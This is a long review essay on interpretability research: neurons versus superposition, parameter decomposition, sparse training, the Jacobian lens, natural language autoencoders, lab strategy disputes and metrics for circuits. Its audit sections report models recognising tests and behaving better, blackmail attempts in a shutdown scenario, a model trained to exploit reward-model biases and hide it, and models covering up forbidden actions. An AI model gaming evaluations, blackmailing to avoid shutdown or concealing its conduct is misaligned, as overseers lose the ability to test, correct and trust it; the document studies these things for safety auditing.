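*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that fires both for a question about a password-cracking program and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. It promotes the word "John" in both cases, because the program is called John the Ripper and the Gospel is attributed to John. An automated description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention John.

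Shone and Dunlap did this work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic. They interpreted the output vectors with the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) use in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* to find concepts that a model is about to put into words. Shone and Dunlap then tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving the neurons' outputs to other layers.

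In about 1 percent or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. This is some evidence against the kind of superposition in Hänni and colleagues' constructions, where a single neuron's output should look like a mixture. The evidence is limited because the lens is designed to find nameable concepts. If a neuron contributes a word together with something that has no name, the lens may show only the word.

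A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. If this holds up, researchers could directly compare neurons in different layers, which would remove one reason for training cross-layer dictionaries.

The results for facts are more mixed. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong, so facts are spread across many neurons, as earlier studies had suggested. But the neurons involved generally represented concepts related to the fact, which means someone could use them to understand how the model recalls it.

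In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap compared neurons with trained methods. An agent or a simple similarity search picked the neurons, using the passages that activate them most, their automated descriptions and their outputs. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering, they worked about as well as trained methods.

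Classifiers trained on labelled examples had also beaten SAE units at detection, but SAEs need extensive training, while neurons come with the model. The steering result is more surprising given AxBench, in which SAE units performed far worse than directions trained for steering. AxBench selected units by labels that describe what makes them fire, whereas Shone and Dunlap also considered what a neuron writes, which may partly explain the difference. The two studies used different concepts and tests, so checking this explanation would require a direct comparison.

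### Where superposition may remain

Even if neurons are readable, a model may still use superposition elsewhere. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that models at or near full capacity use something like it in the residual stream but not in the neurons. One reason is that it is much more necessary in the residual stream. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 459,000 neurons write to a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, so their output vectors would have to overlap even if each neuron wrote exactly one concept.

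Another reason is that interference would add up if the network compressed features in both places, and the network would have to use some of its capacity to remove it. Hänni and colleagues proved that a network can do this, but Linsefors doubts that doing so would justify the capacity used.

Language models appear to store more facts than they have neurons, but each neuron could still have one readable role if the model uses neurons in combination. A neuron that promotes "John", for example, can help with every fact whose answer is John, as long as other neurons determine when it fires. The number of useful combinations is far larger than the number of neurons.

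Some earlier evidence suggests that neurons are easier to interpret in some layers than in others. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* reports on a search for over 100 features in seven language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. In early layers, the models represented many features with combinations of neurons, in superposition. In middle layers, some neurons seemed dedicated to a single higher-level feature, such as the context a text belongs to. If this also holds for newer models, an average over all layers would hide the layers where neurons are hard to interpret.

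Overlap in the residual stream also limits the usefulness of readable neurons because, as in the pentagon, it creates connections between unrelated units. Turner, Wu and Batson studied this interference in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026). They trained a one-layer transformer, rewrote it as direct connections between tokens, positions, features and logits, and scored each connection by how much it affects the output and whether it helps or harms the model's predictions. If researchers could reliably identify the irrelevant and harmful connections, they could delete them and read the circuits from those that remain.

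### Splitting the weights into pieces

Parameter decomposition starts from the weights instead of the activations. It aims to write a network's weights as a sum of simple pieces, so that only a few are necessary for any one input. Each piece would then be a candidate for one mechanism.

For example, the pentagon has five features in two dimensions, and its weight matrix $W$ has one column for each feature. We can split $W$ into five pieces that add up to it, each with one of the columns and zeros everywhere else. Suppose only feature 1 is active and we delete the other four pieces. The readout for feature 1 is still 0.69. Before the ReLU, the other four readouts change from zero or negative values to −0.31, so they are still zero after it. Each feature therefore needs only its own piece when it is active by itself.

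An SAE trained on the two-dimensional activations cannot distinguish features 1 and 3 being active together from feature 2 being active more weakly. The pieces of $W$ distinguish the two cases because they act on the input, where the cases differ. This advantage is smaller in the middle of a language model, because the input to a layer is itself an activation with overlapping features.

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) introduced the first method of this kind, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. Let $\theta$ be all the weights of the network $f$, let $P_c$ be the pieces, and let $T(x)$ be the few pieces with the largest estimated effect on input $x$. Up to the details of each term, APD minimises

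$$\Big\lVert \theta - \sum_c P_c \Big\rVert^2 + \beta\,\Big\lVert f(x;\theta) - f\Big(x;\sum_{c\in T(x)} P_c\Big) \Big\rVert^2 + \gamma \sum_{c\in T(x)} \mathrm{complexity}(P_c).$$

The first term makes the pieces add up to the original weights. The second requires the selected pieces to reproduce the network's output without the others. The third keeps every piece simple, which here means close to low rank. Without the third term, one piece could contain the whole network and still satisfy the first two.

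APD recovered the known mechanisms in toy models, including one whose features were in superposition and one whose mechanisms were spread over several layers. It also found separate pieces for the individual inputs in the disputed network with 50 neurons and 100 inputs.

The method does not scale well. Every piece has as many numbers as the entire network, and the results depend heavily on settings such as the number of pieces selected. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) therefore proposed *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (SPD), which splits each weight matrix separately into pieces of rank one:

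$$W \approx \sum_c \alpha_c\,\beta_c^{\top}.$$

Each piece reads one direction, $\beta_c$, from its input and writes one direction, $\alpha_c$, to its output. For a 4,096 by 14,336 matrix, storing such a piece takes 18,432 numbers instead of 59 million.

Instead of selecting a fixed number of pieces, SPD also uses small auxiliary networks to estimate how important each piece is for an input, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the importance is $q$, training multiplies the piece by a random number between $q$ and 1, so a piece with an importance of 1 stays intact and a piece with an importance of 0 can shrink by any amount. Training requires the output to stay the same under these reductions, while a penalty pushes the importances down. A piece can therefore get a low importance only if the output stays the same when the piece is partly or fully removed and other pieces are randomly reduced too. This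 is a stricter test than removing pieces one at a time, which can make a piece look unimportant because another piece acts as its backup. SPD recovered the mechanisms of toy models more accurately than APD and was less sensitive to its settings.

The first results on transformers were modest. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) extends SPD to sequences of tokens. The method recovered the two-step circuit of a toy model with an induction head, and in GPT-2 small it located pieces for concepts such as golf and basketball. Goodfire applied a later method, VPD, to a language model. Linsefors cites the result as evidence against superposition in neurons, because the MLP blocks had fewer active pieces than neurons.

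The comparison makes sense because each neuron's incoming weights form one row of $W_1$, which is a rank-one piece, so the neurons are one possible decomposition. Training could have found more, finer pieces if the model had used them. But the count is not decisive, because the residual stream is usually several times narrower than the neuron layer, and the same matrix can therefore always be written as a sum of far fewer pieces than there are neurons. The penalty on importance may also favour merging pieces that often occur together, much as sparsity leads SAEs to merge features.

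### Training with most weights at zero

All these methods try to interpret a network after training. In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits*, Leo Gao and several colleagues (2025) changed the training instead. They trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every update, leaving about one weight in a thousand in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has only a few connections, so the network can't easily spread a concept over many neurons.

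To find circuits, they used 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two next tokens. For each task, an algorithm removed as many parts of the model as it could while keeping the loss on the task below a fixed target. It replaced each removed part's activation with its average value. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those found in the same way in dense models with a similar loss on ordinary text.

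One circuit closes a string in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it:

1. The embedding writes single and double quotation marks to the residual stream.
2. Two neurons in the first MLP block combine these signals. One is positive for either kind of mark, so it detects quotation marks in general. The other is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.
3. At the end of the string, an attention head in a later layer uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal from there.
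4. A positive value raises the logit for a double mark, and a negative value raises the logit for a single one.

This circuit is almost as easy to follow as the program a person would write by hand. Unlike a compiled Tracr model, the network learned it from data, along with everything else it learned about Python. The proof circuits that Sheng and Fu could ablate separately also came from a model whose weights were mostly zero.

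Sparse models need roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models with the same ability, so nobody would deploy one in place of a dense model. For a given size, making the weights sparser makes circuits simpler but the model less capable. Larger models offer a better trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond some tens of millions of nonzero weights. They also trained maps between the activations of a sparse model and those of an existing dense one, so that the sparse model could help to explain the dense one. Those results are preliminary, and the approach again faces the problem that a replacement may not work the way the original does.

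## Use on deployed models, and the dispute over the programme's aim

The models companies release are dense, so the people who check them beforehand have to examine systems they only partly understand. Anthropic's interpretability researchers have taken part in several of these checks, mostly using tools that don't break the model into parts.

### Evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

AI companies test for misaligned behaviour by putting a model in invented situations where it might misbehave. The results mean little if the model recognises the test and behaves better because of it. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness".

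When Anthropic ran its existing tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0 percent. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company's researchers derived a direction for evaluation awareness from one pair of contrasting prompts. Subtracting it from the model's activations during the tests raised the rate to about 8 percent. SAEs did no better than this simple direction, despite all the work the field had put into them.

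Changing a model's activations can make it behave worse for unrelated reasons. A second experiment on the same model, using a different tool, makes that explanation for the first result less likely.

### The Jacobian lens

The tool is the Jacobian lens, which Shone and Dunlap also used to interpret neurons. It turns an activation into a ranked list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to produce, either now or later. Gurnee and colleagues calculate how a small change to the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ changes the final residual stream at the same position and at later ones. They then average over positions and 1,000 prompts:

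$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{x,\;t,\;s\ge t}\;\frac{\partial h_{L,s}(x)}{\partial h_{\ell,t}(x)}, \qquad \mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $L$ is the last layer, and $s$ is either position $t$ or a later one. The matrix $J_\ell$ converts an activation into the form it would typically have at the end of the network, and the unembedding $W_U$ then scores every token in the vocabulary. An older method, the logit lens, skips this conversion by setting $J_\ell$ to the identity matrix, which works tolerably in late layers but badly in early ones.

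Averaging is meant to remove effects that depend on one context. Suppose a direction raises the score of "fake" by 2, 3 and 1 in three prompts. Its average effect is 2, so the lens associates it with "fake". Another direction might raise the score by 6 in one prompt and lower it by 4 and 2 in the others. Its average effect is 0, so the lens would miss its effect in the first prompt.

In Sonnet 4.5, the lens gives meaningful words from about 38 to 92 percent of the way through the layers. Earlier readouts are mostly noise, and later ones just show the next token. Within this range, about 25 of the lens's directions are typically active at once, and they account for no more than 10 percent of the variance in the activations.

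Gurnee and colleagues found that a small part of a model's representation of a concept has a large effect on what the model reports. They asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They split each concept's representation into a part that a few lens directions could express and a remainder. The first part accounted for a median of 6 to 7 percent of the variance. Swapping it for that of another concept put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent when they swapped the remainder, scaled to the same size.

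Some of this follows from the lens's design, which selects directions by their effect on later words. More surprisingly, the lens also picks up steps the model never writes down. When the model was told to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying an unrelated sentence, the readout went from "arithmetic" through "nine" to "seven".

Gurnee and colleagues compare these representations to the global workspace proposed by a theory of how information becomes consciously accessible in the brain. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026) accepts that the lens finds something significant whether or not that comparison holds, but warns that it is easy to read too much into results interpreted after the fact.

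In the experiment on evaluation awareness, Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 the role of an assistant with access to a company's email. The assistant learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut it down that day. Before the model wrote anything, the lens showed words such as "leverage" and "survival", but also "fake" and "fictional". The researchers removed the directions for 28 words and word fragments like "fake" and "fictional" from the layers where the lens works.

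| | Normal model | Directions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the model called the situation a test | 71 percent | 3 percent |
| Runs in which it attempted blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 |

The altered model was compared with the unaltered one, so general damage from the alteration could explain part of the change. But in most altered runs the model still refused, and reasoned coherently that blackmail is wrong. Together with the earlier audit, this is good evidence that recognising the test was one reason for the model's good behaviour, though clearly not the only one.

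The lens can only name concepts that have a single token. It shows "prompt injection", an attack hidden in text that a model reads, as two separate words. A readout of "spider", "legs" and "eight" also doesn't show how the model relates the three. According to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* of October 2026, some token positions contribute very noisy gradients that corrupt the average. A revised version, the J++ lens, fits separate matrices to clusters of activations and learns which clusters to discard. It recovers the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably.

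### Turning activations into sentences

A sentence can express relations that a list of words can't. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two language models, both copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives one activation $h$ and writes a description $z$ of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimises

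$$L = \mathbb{E}_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathrm{AV}(\cdot\mid h)}\,\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert^2,$$

where AV is the verbaliser and AR the reconstructor. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that allow a better reconstruction.

This loss does not require the description to be readable or true. When training started from plain copies of the model, the verbaliser produced nonsense, so the team first trained both parts on text summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. After this step, the pair explained 30 to 40 percent of the variance in the activations. Reinforcement learning raised this to 60 to 80 percent.

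A natural language autoencoder might still hide information in its wording, as a code between the two models. To test this, the team paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

Anthropic used the method in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 to investigate why early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one transcript, the descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, and even before the user mentioned vodka. Across the five transcripts the team examined, the descriptions repeatedly referred to the language of the eventual reply and almost never to other foreign languages.

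The auditors suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language, and they found such examples when they searched the training data. This check doesn't depend on the autoencoder, which makes the case unusually convincing, although only retraining without the examples would prove that they caused the behaviour.

A second case concerned honesty. The auditors gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer is 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. According to the descriptions, it had worked out the answer before it called the tool. The descriptions referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the team concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive.

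An attribution graph supported the first part of this account. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active on the original problem, and the model attended more strongly to this earlier result than to the tool's output. The graph gave much less support to the claim about deception, which matters more for safety.

### Does the verbaliser read the activation or guess?

An activation contains a lot of information about the text that produced it, so the verbaliser, a capable language model, could work out roughly what the text was and then invent a plausible account of what a model would think about it. The first stage of training may encourage this, because Opus 4.5 wrote the summaries from the text alone, under instructions to describe what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of a passage.

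The descriptions include some invented details. Given a passage on Korean history, the verbaliser named a historical source that does not appear in the passage. Claims about general themes were right more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. Removing a true claim tended to hurt reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference was not reliable enough to check individual claims. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, although reconstruction improved.

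All of these checks concern claims about the input, which anyone can compare with the text, but there is no similar reference for claims about the model's thinking. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) avoids calling even an implausible description false, because nobody can rule out that it reflects the underlying computation.

This matters most for evaluation awareness. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each of Opus 4.6's responses and flagged the transcript if the description for any of them referred to a test. They flagged 4 percent of ordinary coding sessions and more than 5 percent of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never said that it was being tested.

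When the researchers rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more realistic, the flagged share fell or stayed the same on every one. But a verbaliser that only guesses from the text would probably produce the same result. One description that counted as awareness mentions a "complex GPQA-style question", a reference to a well-known science test, but a model can recognise the style of a question without believing that it is being tested.

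A steering experiment is more informative because it shows that the descriptions respond to a change made directly in the activations. When the team added or subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness, the share of transcripts flagged rose or fell accordingly on all six evaluations. But the descriptions can also miss awareness that is plainly there. On the blackmail test, the method flagged fewer transcripts than a simple reading of the responses did. Even the descriptions of tokens next to the model's open statement that it was being tested often didn't mention testing.

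The researchers also ran a test with a known answer, using a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that another Anthropic team had trained to exploit supposed biases in reward models (the systems that score answers during training) and to conceal that it did so. Some of its training documents described an invented Oxford study of these biases. An auditing agent with access to a natural language autoencoder could identify the cause of the behaviour without the training data, but sparse autoencoders did not reliably help.

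This shows that the tool can be useful, but not whether the verbaliser read the explanation from the model's activations or guessed it. The verbaliser began as a copy of the altered model, so its weights also contained knowledge of the invented study. It might have recognised a recipe with an odd amount of chocolate, one of the supposed biases, and supplied the explanation from its own knowledge. The team had also chosen the layer where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. Autoencoders trained on a later layer described individual biases but not the idea that connects them.

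The Jacobian lens provides some independent support, because it uses a fixed matrix and doesn't generate explanations that could be made up. Gurnee and colleagues applied it to a model trained with the same hidden objective, and found "reward" and "bias" among the top 25 words even on neutral questions such as "What is 17 times 23?". Neither word appeared for a model without the objective. The researchers knew which words to look for, though, and an auditor who didn't know would have to notice them among the other readouts.

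### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced that it had given up the goal of complete reverse engineering, partly out of disappointment, and would focus instead on problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* lists obstacles that had shown little sign of going away, such as the error in SAE reconstructions and self-repair that makes ablation results hard to interpret. Existing methods also worked poorly on large models that act as agents and reason at length.

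The team criticised itself for spending much of 2024 improving how accurately and sparsely SAEs reconstruct activations, without knowing how a given error affected its understanding of a model. It learned more from concrete tasks, including those on which SAEs did worse than simple probes. It still considers SAEs useful for finding things nobody thought to look for.

The team now recommends starting from a long-term goal and choosing a task on current models that would show progress towards it. For evaluation awareness, the goal is for models to behave the same way whether or not they are being tested, and the task is to suppress this awareness in a current model that has it. The team advises researchers to try simple methods first, such as prompting, probes and steering, and to develop new ones only if those fail. The work should be useful within about ten years, and the team gives extra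 weight to the possibility that very powerful AI arrives within two to five years.

Some critics think this approach discourages the most important discoveries. One commenter on the post argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had developed them. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small steps. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects more specifically that if interpretability has to beat easier methods that ignore a model's internals, the work that survives will be whatever passes that test, whether or not it explains anything.

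### The case for full understanding

Leo Gao, who had worked on the weight-sparse transformers at OpenAI, defended the original goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares partial methods to finding a bug by printing a few variables at a time, where each experiment gives a little information and the resulting picture can be misleading. With a proper debugger, a programmer can see at once which assumptions were wrong. This ability would matter most when two explanations predict the same behaviour, for example when a model may be pretending to share its developers' goals.

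He also argues that a fix that works for unknown reasons can stop working without warning on future models, whereas someone who understands why it works has a better chance of predicting the failure. The steering of Sonnet 4.5 doesn't test this argument, because it shows only that a partial method worked on one model.

Gao also disputes the claim that the ambitious programme has no way to measure progress. Researchers can replace activations with values predicted from written explanations, or apply causal scrubbing to a circuit, and measure how much performance the model loses. Every method currently scores zero on the strictest of these tests, so researchers use weaker ones and try to move to stricter ones over time. As evidence of progress, Gao points out that the indirect-object circuit needed over two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, while his team's circuits explain roughly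 comparable behaviour with about half a dozen channels and neurons. He admits that the comparison is harder to make because his models were built to be readable. His next target is a fully interpretable model on the scale of GPT-1, which OpenAI released in 2018.

The most serious objection in the comments on his post is that nobody can hold all the detail of a large model in mind. The commenter argues that looking up details as needed doesn't solve this, because a perfect answer to even one question requires ruling out hidden structure elsewhere in the model that would invalidate it. If good but imperfect arguments are enough, the commenter adds, it is unclear how the ambitious programme differs from the pragmatic one. Another commenter replied that the pragmatic methods can ultimately achieve less, because training a model against a warning signal tends to teach it to hide whatever triggers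 the signal. Deeper understanding might let developers correct the cause instead.

Gao acknowledges that full understanding may be impossible. Google DeepMind's team doesn't want ambitious work to stop and calls it one bet among several. They disagree mainly about how to judge that work's progress. The team wants to see results on practical tasks, while Gao wants increasingly strict tests of the explanations themselves.

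### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic had done more than any other company to pursue the ambitious goal of fully decomposing large models into parts. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) announced that the company's interpretability team had moved away from that goal. The team now favours research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and research that describes a model's thinking at other levels of abstraction.

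One reason to use interpretability on deployed models is that reading their written reasoning may become a less reliable safeguard. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is that models have done real harm. Claude and other systems have attacked real people and computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what the model was representing when it acted.

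Lindsey argues that improving, testing and deploying monitors that inspect activations directly becomes more urgent as written reasoning becomes less informative. Computing requirements limit the choice of tools. A natural language autoencoder writes about 500 tokens for each activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. The Jacobian lens needs little more than one matrix multiplication per layer.

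Gao's arguments concern models that don't exist yet, so Anthropic's decision doesn't refute them. The new tools still depend on the older programme for some of their evidence. The attribution graph in the 491 case was built from learned features, and without such methods the auditors would have had less to compare the verbaliser's account with.

### How far the audits can be trusted

Most of the detailed cases come from Anthropic, which made the models and the tools and chose which cases to publish. Its researchers estimated how often attribution graphs gave satisfying insight, but have not published a similar estimate for the lens or the autoencoder. Gurnee and colleagues report that some readouts make no sense to them, but haven't measured how often this happens.

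Outsiders can't always repeat the experiments. In one, a system prompt hinted that even numbers would earn a reward, and Opus 4.6 gave even numbers although the user had asked for odd ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the autoencoder's descriptions and turned the difference into a steering direction, which made the model give many more odd numbers. The effect depended on small details of the prompt and apparently can't be reproduced with the public version of the model.

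In the language-switching case, the auditors would have found the faulty training data even if the verbaliser had guessed the user's native language by luck. A successful audit is therefore weak evidence that a description is correct. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also acknowledge that their method can't reveal the algorithm a model uses.

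## What a joint evaluation of circuits and features would require

Researchers judge an SAE by how accurately and sparsely it reconstructs activations, a circuit by how much of a behaviour it recovers, and a steering direction by how much it changes the output. Barez and colleagues point out that someone who wants to steer a model could use any of the three. However, the three measures have no common scale, so an explained variance of 65 percent cannot be compared directly with a faithfulness of 87 percent.

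Studies that use the same word may also measure different things. In work on the indirect-object circuit, a circuit is complete if it and the model still behave alike after researchers remove the same parts from both. Arora and colleagues define completeness as the share of the model's score that survives when they ablate the circuit, so a perfect circuit scores 0. In attribution graphs, completeness is the share of the nodes' input that comes from explained sources, and 1 is ideal. Researchers also use "feature" for several things, and *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists neurons, directions, dictionary units and circuit nodes among them.

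### Five dimensions

In November 2026, Barez and colleagues proposed scoring every method on five dimensions. They start from $s(S,x)$, the drop in a model's score on input $x$ when researchers ablate or patch the parts $S$. They represent the behaviour $B$ with a set of prompts, and $s(S,B)$ is the average of $s(S,x)$ over those prompts.

The first dimension, attribution faithfulness, concerns the importance $a(S,x)$ that a method assigns to the parts. One can correlate it with the measured effect:

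$$\text{agreement} = \rho_{x\sim B}\big(a(S,x),\,s(S,x)\big).$$

A correlation is unaffected by scale, so it would not reveal overestimates like EAP's. Barez and colleagues therefore suggest also reporting the average size of the error.

Completeness is how much of the behaviour the parts account for. For SAEs this can be the loss recovered. A measure that works for any kind of part is coverage, the share of prompts on which the parts have an effect of at least $\tau$:

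$$\text{coverage} = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim B}\,\mathbf{1}\big[\,|s(S,x)| \ge \tau\,\big].$$

Coverage is a weak test on its own. If the threshold $\tau$ is 0.1 and a head changes the logit difference by 0.2 on every prompt, its coverage is 100 percent, even if the full difference is 3.5.

For stability, researchers run the method $K$ times with different random seeds and average the similarity between the sets of parts $\mathcal F_i$ that it finds:

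$$\text{stability} = \frac{1}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i\ne j}\mathrm{Align}(\mathcal F_i,\mathcal F_j).$$

Three runs with pairwise overlaps of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 have a stability of 0.5. Similar checks can use paraphrased prompts or slightly different settings.

Causal validity has three parts. Let $M$ be the average score of the full model, $M_{-S}$ the score with $S$ ablated and $M_S$ the score with everything except $S$ ablated. Then

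$$\text{necessity} = 1-\frac{M_{-S}}{M},\qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{M_S}{M},\qquad \text{specificity} = \frac{|s(S,B)|}{\sum_{B'}|s(S,B')|},$$

where $B'$ runs over the target behaviour and a set of control behaviours.

Necessity and sufficiency scores can both mislead. The name movers in GPT-2 small would have a necessity of only 0.05, because backup heads take over when they are removed. Sufficiency does not subtract the score on corrupted prompts, so if that score is 0.5 and the full model's is 4.0, an empty circuit could have a sufficiency of 0.125.

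In Li and Subramani's results, ablating the heads and MLP blocks found only in the addition circuit removed 95 percent of accuracy on addition and an average of 25 percent on the five other tasks. This gives a specificity of about 95 / (95 + 5 × 25) = 0.43, compared with 0.17 for parts that damage all six tasks equally. With 20 control tasks that each lost 25 percent, the same parts would score only 0.16, so the score means little unless every evaluation uses the same control tasks.

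The last dimension is human interpretability. One measure is how much an explanation improves people's predictions of what the model will do on new inputs:

$$\text{utility} = P(\text{correct}\mid\text{explanation}) - P(\text{correct}\mid\text{no explanation}).$$

The subtraction matters because people, like the language model agents that described planted circuits, can often guess a task from a few examples.

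Barez and colleagues recommend a protocol with five steps:

1. Choose the model, layers and behaviour, and define what counts as success.
2. Choose baselines, such as random directions, principal components, single neurons and supervised probes.
3. Apply the method several times with different seeds and settings.
4. Measure all five dimensions.
5. Report every result, including failures and behaviour that remains unexplained.

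They acknowledge that other formulas may be equally good, that thresholds such as $\tau$ may lack a theoretical basis, and that measuring everything could require too many resources for large studies. Human studies are slow and subjective, and a method that does well on factual recall may do badly on reasoning.

Another limitation is that the framework recommends different measures for different methods. To assess completeness, it suggests reconstruction and loss recovered for SAEs, but coverage and recovered behaviour for circuits. Two teams could follow the protocol exactly and still get results that can't be compared. A joint test therefore has to standardise how researchers answer the framework's questions.

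### Conditions for a fair comparison

All methods would need to explain the same behaviour in the same model, with the same corrupted prompts and the same replacement activations. Changing only the replacement activations can change which circuit ranks higher. Geng and colleagues tested pairs of equal-sized versions of the published circuit for comparing years. Faithfulness ranked the worse version higher in 4.4 percent of pairs when the replacement activations came from other prompts, and in 53.4 percent when they were zeros.

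The final measurements should use the original model. A method may use a simplified copy to find its parts, but a good score on the copy can come from the copy's own errors. Arora and colleagues used a simplified copy to choose neurons, then ran their final tests on the original model.

An evaluation should count every component left running normally as part of the explanation, whether or not the circuit diagram includes it. This includes error nodes, the MLP blocks in the indirect-object study, and the attention heads behind the neuron circuits for subject–verb agreement. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports circuits of learned features in Pythia-70M that were given the embedding and first-layer features without counting them. Their faithfulness was still either much lower or much higher than 1. Two circuits in Gemma-2-2B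 scored 0.07 and 0.23.

Scores far above 1 are hard to interpret, and averaging can hide errors in both directions. Wu and Barez (2025), in *Query Circuits*, propose a score for each prompt that always lies between 0 and 1:

$$1-\min\left(\left|\frac{M-C}{M-M'}\right|,\,1\right).$$

Here $M$, $C$ and $M'$ are the scores of the full model, the circuit and the corrupted run. In the earlier example, the model scores 1 and 5 on two prompts and the circuit scores 3 on both, so the ratio of their averages is 100 percent. If the corrupted run scores 0, this formula gives the circuit 0 on the first prompt and 0.6 on the second, for an average of 0.3.

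A faithful circuit should also reproduce the model's mistakes. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) measures agreement separately on prompts the model gets right and those it gets wrong. GPT-2 small ranks the wrong name above the right one in 0.7 percent of indirect-object sentences. A circuit that always ranked the right name higher would agree with the model on 99.3 percent of these sentences but reproduce none of its errors.

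Random sets of parts and untrained networks are necessary as null baselines, and repeated runs show whether a difference is larger than the noise. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) treats each measurement as a random draw of an input and an intervention, with a score between 0 and 1. The same statistics then apply to different kinds of claim, although each claim keeps its own score. For any score in this range, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees with 95 percent confidence that the average of $n$ independent draws is within

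$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln 40}{2n}}$$

of the true value. This is 0.21 for 40 prompts and 0.04 for 1,000. The bound is pessimistic, but it suggests caution about differences of 0.1 on a test set of 40 pairs, which is what Arora and colleagues used for each task.

Finally, an explanation should let researchers predict results they have not yet measured. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding partly as the ability to predict a network's behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs. Researchers can't make such predictions from a list of heads until they specify what the heads do. In a joint test, each team would have to submit its predictions for new prompts and interventions before seeing the results.

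### An invented comparison

Suppose a model the size of GPT-2 small has an average logit difference of 4.0 on prompts that test some behaviour and 0.5 on corrupted prompts. One team submits 20 attention heads, another submits 100 features learned by SAEs on the outputs of the 12 MLP blocks, and a third submits 100 MLP neurons.

The heads alone give a logit difference of 3.3, or a faithfulness of 0.80. The neurons give 2.95, or 0.70. The learned features give 3.5, or 0.86, if the error nodes keep their normal values. If the error nodes also take their values from the corrupted prompts, the logit difference falls to 1.9 and the faithfulness to 0.40. The learned features therefore rank first or last depending on which values the error nodes take.

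| Circuit | Faithfulness | Random set of the same size | Numbers kept per position | Agreement between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 heads | 0.80 | 0.30 | 1,280 | 0.75 |
| 100 learned features, error nodes kept | 0.86 | 0.50 | 9,316 | 0.30 |
| 100 learned features, error nodes replaced | 0.40 | 0.15 | 100 | 0.30 |
| 100 neurons | 0.70 | 0.15 | 100 | 0.45 |

The random sets score above zero because some parts run normally in each row, namely the MLP blocks in the first row and the attention heads in the others. In the second row, the error nodes also raise the score.

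Subtracting the random score puts the neurons first at 0.55, followed by the heads at 0.50, the learned features with error nodes at 0.36, and the learned features without them at 0.25. Dividing each of these gains by the largest gain possible, 1 minus the random score, puts the learned features with error nodes back in first place at 0.72, followed by the heads at 0.71 and the neurons at 0.65. Both corrections are reasonable, so it is safer to publish the uncorrected scores with the baselines.

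Circuit sizes are equally hard to compare. The circuit made of heads has the fewest units, but each head in a model like this computes 64 numbers at a position, while a neuron or learned feature computes one. An error node is a vector of 768 numbers, so keeping 12 of them adds 9,216 and makes the most faithful circuit by far the largest when size is measured in numbers rather than units.

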